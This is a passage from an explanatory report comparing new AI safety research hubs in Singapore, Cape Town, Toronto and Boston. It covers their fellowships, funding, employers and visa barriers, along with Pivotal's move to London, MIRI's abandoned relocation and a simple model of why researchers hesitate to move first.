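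The hub's first fellowship was due to run from 21 September to 4 December 2026. *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open* listed S$5,000 (about US$3,900) a month, housing, travel and up to US$30,000 of computing per project. The confirmed mentors came from Oxford, the National University of Singapore, FAR.AI, and Tsinghua and Fudan universities in China. Few programmes in Berkeley or London offer that mix of mentors. But applicants needed a record of strong technical work, so someone who had just finished an introductory course would have had little chance. It is too early to know whether any of the fellows stayed in Singapore.

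Foreigners may also find it hard to work for the hub permanently. In 2025 it advertised for an executive director, whose duties would include recruiting leading experts for a residency programme. The job paid S$120,000–150,000 a year and came without visa sponsorship. A year later, *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed a research engineer job at the hub that could be done from Singapore, London, San Francisco or remotely, so some of the hub's staff may live in London or San Francisco rather than Singapore.

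Distance is also a drawback. Mariushobbhahn and colleagues warned that East Asian time zones make it hard to schedule meetings with EA organisations elsewhere. In winter, when a London mentor starts work at nine, it is already five in the afternoon for a fellow in Singapore.

### Cape Town

Cape Town's main organiser is AI Safety South Africa, now called the Cape Institute for Safe AI. It describes its purpose as developing talent in Southern Africa (*Cape Institute for Safe AI*). When it was raising money in 2025 for its first international fellowship, one of its aims was to establish Cape Town as "a global AI safety hub".

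Africa's first cooperative AI fellowship ran from January to April 2026. Ten fellows studied how AI systems work with one another and with humans. About 1% of applicants got a place, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. MATS made offers to about 5% of its applicants that summer, so a fellowship in a new hub is not necessarily easier to get into.

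It was much cheaper to run, though. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* puts the full cost at about $20,500 per fellow, including a stipend of roughly $9,400. The MATS stipend alone is $19,200. The organisers also wanted to give researchers who face strict visa rules elsewhere an alternative. The cohort included someone from Sudan, whose citizens the United States now bars.

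None of the eight mentors named by the Cooperative AI Foundation worked at a South African institution. Three worked in or near the other cities compared here: Tan Zhi-Xuan in Singapore, Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto and Michiel Bakker at MIT. The research managers who helped fellows day to day were in Cape Town. They included Claude Formanek, who was a doctoral student at the University of Cape Town when the organisers sought funding.

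The money also came from abroad. By autumn 2025, AI Safety South Africa had received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy and $134,000 from the UK's AI Security Institute. The fellowship had another $30,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a pledge of $100,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation. The total of about $380,000 suggests that a group with good contacts doesn't need funders in the same city, though an individual who wants to meet grantmakers in person is at a disadvantage.

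People who already live in Cape Town can apply for a desk in the Cape Institute for Safe AI's office on Kloof Street. On the application form, they describe their involvement in AI safety and how they would contribute to the community, for example by volunteering at events. The form does not require a reference from someone in Berkeley. Applications usually take two to three weeks to process.

The University of Cape Town has a separate centre, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace, and Security, which it launched with the Global Centre on AI Governance on 28 September 2025, according to UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*. Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry fund it, according to UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub*. Its work includes strengthening African institutions and protecting women and girls from synthetic content and disinformation.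 It could become a good employer for governance researchers, but an interpretability researcher would probably find little to do there.

### Toronto and Boston

Toronto seems to serve mainly people who already have work, since its shared office, Trajectory Labs, hosts independent researchers and remote employees. Canada also has a government AI safety institute, whose partners include Toronto's Vector Institute, Mila in Montreal and Amii in Edmonton, according to Amii's *Canadian AI Safety Institute*. The institute brings research money and expertise to the field, but spreads them across several cities.

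Toronto also has a university that mariushobbhahn and colleagues rated among the best places in the world for AI, and Canada's immigration system is relatively welcoming to skilled workers. An engineer who isn't selected in the H-1B lottery could live in Toronto and work for an American nonprofit, if the nonprofit can employ people in Canada.

Organisers have been trying for years to make better use of Boston's universities and talent. In March 2022, one wrote that they were "working on making Boston a much better hub", and an EA office was opening at Harvard around that time. In 2025, Topaz and Covarrubias were again asking who would use a Boston AI safety office. The form *AI Safety Office in Cambridge, MA* asks how long people would like to work there and whether they already live in Boston. The answers could help show whether the office would mainly give local people a place to work or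 bring new people to the city.

It is unclear how far these plans have got. *There should be more AI safety hubs* lists Boston among the cities with a workspace friendly to AI safety, but a reader commented on the same post that a Boston hub was long overdue.

Boston also has a summer research fellowship, run by the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI). Applicants fill in a form, have a 15-minute interview with CBAI, may take a test for a particular mentor, and then talk to that mentor. According to Opportunity Desk (2026), CBAI accepts foreign students who already have permission to work in the United States but can't sponsor visas. Boston is therefore no easier for a Nigerian in Lagos to reach than Berkeley.

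| | Singapore | Cape Town | Toronto | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Organisers' hub open by 2025; FAR.AI office 2026 | Training by 2024; first international fellowship 2026 | Shared office open by 2025 | EA office 2022; AI safety office proposed 2025 |
| Known staff | Small team at the hub | At least three in operations in 2025 | – | – |
| Known funding | $50 million for the government's research centre | About $380,000 received or pledged by late 2025 | – | – |
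| Permanent employers | Government institute, universities, FAR.AI, the hub | University, the local organiser | University, research institutes | Universities, a few nonprofits |
| Resident mentors | Some | Few | Some | Some |
| Resident or visiting funders | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Shared office | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| People who stayed after a programme | Too early to tell | No count | No count | No count |

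The most important gap is in the last row. An organiser could fill it by recording where each fellow lives and works a year after the fellowship, and separating those who already lived in the city from those who came for the fellowship.

### Whether employers or organisers come first

London had DeepMind for more than a decade before most of its specialised nonprofits appeared, and San Francisco's safety jobs are largely at AI companies. Singapore and Toronto have a partly similar foundation of government money and established AI research. The AI safety communities in Cape Town and Boston began mainly with organisers, although both cities have strong universities.

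Organisers can start a hub quickly and cheaply. In *Bridge Funding for the Sydney AI Safety Hub (SASH)*, Kyriacos planned to begin with eight desks and expected 25 to 40 AI safety professionals to use them over a year. At the expected occupancy of 50–75%, four to six people would be there on a typical day, which is enough for company but won't produce many job openings.

Jan Kulveit, who was recruiting people to Prague in 2022, thought it "between 'hard' and 'almost impossible'" to start a community without a strong effort by a local group. He wrote that deciding from a distance that Japan should have a hub produces nothing. Prague then had the equivalent of 10 to 20 full-time staff on projects about the long-term future, with about ten more openings expected that year, though not all of these jobs would have been in AI safety.

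Singapore's hub is a partial exception because its founder came from elsewhere, though he found local partners. The government's interest in AI safety also gave employers such as FAR.AI a reason to come, which an organiser alone could hardly have done.

### The AI companies' new offices

A large AI company could improve a new hub's prospects by putting a safety team there. Anthropic opened an office in Singapore on 14 October 2026, its fifth in the Asia-Pacific region after South Korea, Japan, India and Australia. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that the company listed 12 jobs in Singapore that day, in fields including sales, marketing, recruitment and finance. The article mentions no safety roles. Anthropic wouldn't say how many people it planned to employ there.

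Anthropic agreed to hold technical exchanges with the Singaporean government on testing its models. Any new safety jobs from this agreement may therefore be at government agencies rather than in Anthropic's office.

OpenAI has also opened a lab in Singapore, according to Blockport's *OpenAI opens Singapore lab; IMDA revises agentic AI rules*, but it isn't clear whether the lab employs safety researchers. There also seems to be no public count of safety roles at Anthropic's other Asia-Pacific offices. Companies usually send sales staff to a new market before researchers, so one day's vacancies can't show what the Singapore office will look like in three years. For now, a new Anthropic office in a city gives a safety researcher little reason to move there.

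Chinese companies may offer more opportunities to people who can work in China. In September 2026, the *Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed an AI security researcher job at MiniMax, in Beijing or Shanghai. But MiniMax is hiring in its home country, and AI security can mean protecting a company's systems rather than preventing catastrophes.

### Pivotal's move from Switzerland

Pivotal Research ran its fellowship in Switzerland before moving it to London. Switzerland has much of what a hub needs. Mariushobbhahn and colleagues praised its living standards, high wages and AI research at ETH Zurich, and noted that Google and other technology companies have offices in Zurich.

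Pivotal said on the EA Forum that it moved its fellowship to London mainly because Switzerland has a comparatively small network of people working on global catastrophic risks. It expected fellows to meet many more of them in London, especially at LISA. The rest of the organisation did not move.

Pivotal had also learned that a fellowship is a poor way to build a hub. Fellows go home or take jobs elsewhere when it ends, so few are still around when the next group arrives. The hubs in Singapore and Cape Town both rely partly on three-month fellowships, so they risk the same problem. Their shared offices, which stay open between cohorts, may help.

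Pivotal was not very concerned about access to mentors, because it expected most meetings between fellows and mentors to be online in either country. If it is right, Cape Town's distance from mentors is a smaller weakness than its shortage of employers, since a fellow can talk to a mentor at MIT from anywhere but will meet few potential employers by chance where there are hardly any.

Pivotal replied in a short forum comment, without figures on how many fellows had stayed in Switzerland or how many later stayed in London. The organization still saw value in spreading the field out and was considering other projects away from the established hubs.

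### MIRI's search for a new home

MIRI came close to leaving Berkeley. In autumn 2020, an employee commented on *The rationalist community's location problem* that MIRI was "very seriously considering" a move, most likely to Canada or elsewhere in the United States. The area around Toronto and rural New Hampshire were early favourites.

By May 2021, MIRI had announced that it would move "with high probability". According to *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion*, its most important requirement was a place where researchers could think unusually clearly. MIRI hoped to buy a campus of at least 20 acres, preferably more than 50, that was quiet and close to nature but within driving distance of a city. Staff had spent hundreds of hours searching and narrowed the options to about 30 parts of the country.

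One of MIRI's two leading sites for a campus was near Bellingham, a town of 90,000 in Washington State between Seattle and Vancouver, where homes cost about 40% as much per square foot as in Berkeley. The other was near Peekskill, a town of 24,000 about 70 minutes by train from New York. MIRI thought it equally likely that it would give up on a campus and move into ordinary offices in a city such as Reno, Nevada.

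An Open Philanthropy employee, speaking personally, objected that both towns were too far from major cities and that this would seriously hamper hiring. The employee thought people with working partners would be the most likely to turn MIRI down, because couples can more easily find two good jobs in a large city. Another reader replied that staff near Peekskill could live in New York and commute, at least if they could work from home part of the week.

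On 28 June, Blake Borgeson, the board member leading the search, announced that MIRI would stay. The main reason was that MIRI had become less sure of its research strategy and didn't want to make a costly move based on a guess about what it would need in two or five years. The leading sites had also lost some of their appeal. Bellingham seemed too isolated and too dark in winter, and Peekskill was in an area with one of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country.

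Staying looks like the right decision in hindsight. MIRI wanted the campus mainly as a quiet place for researchers to think, but in 2024 it shifted its focus from technical research to policy and communications, which probably benefit less from seclusion.

Jones cites MIRI's failure to move as an example of how hard it is to shift a gathering place. But MIRI said it stayed mainly because it was uncertain about its own plans, and it could have had the same doubts in a city with no AI safety community. Concern about the community seems to have played some part, because MIRI worried about isolation in Bellingham. MIRI also planned to let some staff live and work elsewhere, a more modest way of loosening its ties to Berkeley.

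### Why nobody wants to go first

Someone choosing where to live has to guess where everyone else will go. Suppose 100 researchers live in Berkeley. Each gains one point for every ten colleagues in the same city, and each would like Denver two points more, colleagues aside. Each has 9.9 points now and would have 11.9 if they all moved to Denver.

But a person who moves alone has only two points. Moving is worthwhile only once 40 others are in Denver, so the first 40 have to accept a loss and hope that more will follow. If the move stops halfway, with 50 people in each city, those in Denver have 6.9 points and those in Berkeley have 4.9. Both groups are worse off than before anyone moved.

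One solution is an assurance contract, in which people promise to move only if enough others sign. A participant in the 2020 discussion proposed one with perhaps 50 signatures, but was probably too attached to a group house to join. The idea was inspired by the Free State Project, which persuaded 20,000 libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire. Many of them did not move, and people who sign a new contract might not either. In the Denver example, 50 signers would be worse off after moving unless others followed, while 81 would be enough even if nobody else did.

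Researchers don't agree that Denver, or anywhere else, is better than the existing hubs. Over the years, mingyuan had heard people suggest Prague, Blackpool, a castle, a private island and wherever they were from. The pandemic removed some obstacles to moving, since people could work from anywhere and get out of expensive leases more easily, but the rationalist community still didn't settle on a new home. In *Location Discussion Takeaways*, mingyuan estimated that at least 400 rationalists had lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic, and concluded that any new location had to be easy for the rest to move to, with jobs, visas and an airport.

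New hubs avoid some of this difficulty by starting with people who are already there. A remote worker in Toronto, for example, can rent a desk without anyone having to move from Berkeley. The problem returns when the hub tries to grow, because employers want local candidates before they open an office, and good candidates leave if there are no employers. A government can solve this by paying for the first jobs. A funder could do the same by guaranteeing a new nonprofit's costs for several years if it hires in the city.

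Visits are an easier way to begin. mingyuan reported a 2020 suggestion that staff of Bay Area organisations spend a couple of months living near local groups elsewhere, and the residency programme that Singapore's hub planned in 2025 is similar. A researcher who spends two months in Singapore can get to know people there well enough to recommend them, without anyone permanently changing jobs or countries.

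### Staying or leaving

The limited evidence from Cape Town suggests that the city has mostly prepared people for jobs elsewhere. Leo Hyams, who runs AI Safety South Africa, had helped at least ten people make major career decisions by 2025. Those he named included a software engineer at BlueDot Impact in London and a MATS fellow. He also mentioned people who had published safety papers, which they may have done without moving away.

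An earlier training camp, held in South Africa in November 2024, had 24 participants. According to the organisers' report on Manifund, a third of the participants later applied for entry-level positions, such as Anthropic's fellowship. All of them passed the first screening, and about two reached the later stages. Some of the others stayed to build the field locally, and participants founded the first AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. The report counts applications rather than jobs, so it can't show how many careers the camp changed.

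South Africans can also work for foreign organisations from home. A team of four led by Hyams completed four paid research tasks for the UK's AI Security Institute, which later gave AI Safety South Africa its research grant. The team members built a track record with a leading employer, apparently without moving to London. Contract work like this may be a more realistic model for Cape Town than waiting for a large employer to arrive, although it is less secure than a permanent job.

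Singapore is the most likely to offer complete careers. A researcher there could in principle do the hub's fellowship, join FAR.AI and later move to a university or government agency without leaving the city. Nobody seems to have done this yet, and the first fellows have only just finished. Singapore also plans to open Kampong AI by 2028, with space for up to 70 companies and 200 homes. The AI Safety Hub is among the organisations interested in moving in, according to W.Media's *Singapore to build Kampong AI, its first AI park*.

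A person can already have a long career in the field in Toronto, but usually for an employer elsewhere. That suits an experienced researcher with a remote job and a family in Ontario. A new graduate can get a desk near these researchers and learn from them, but would probably still have to apply to MATS or GovAI to find a first job.
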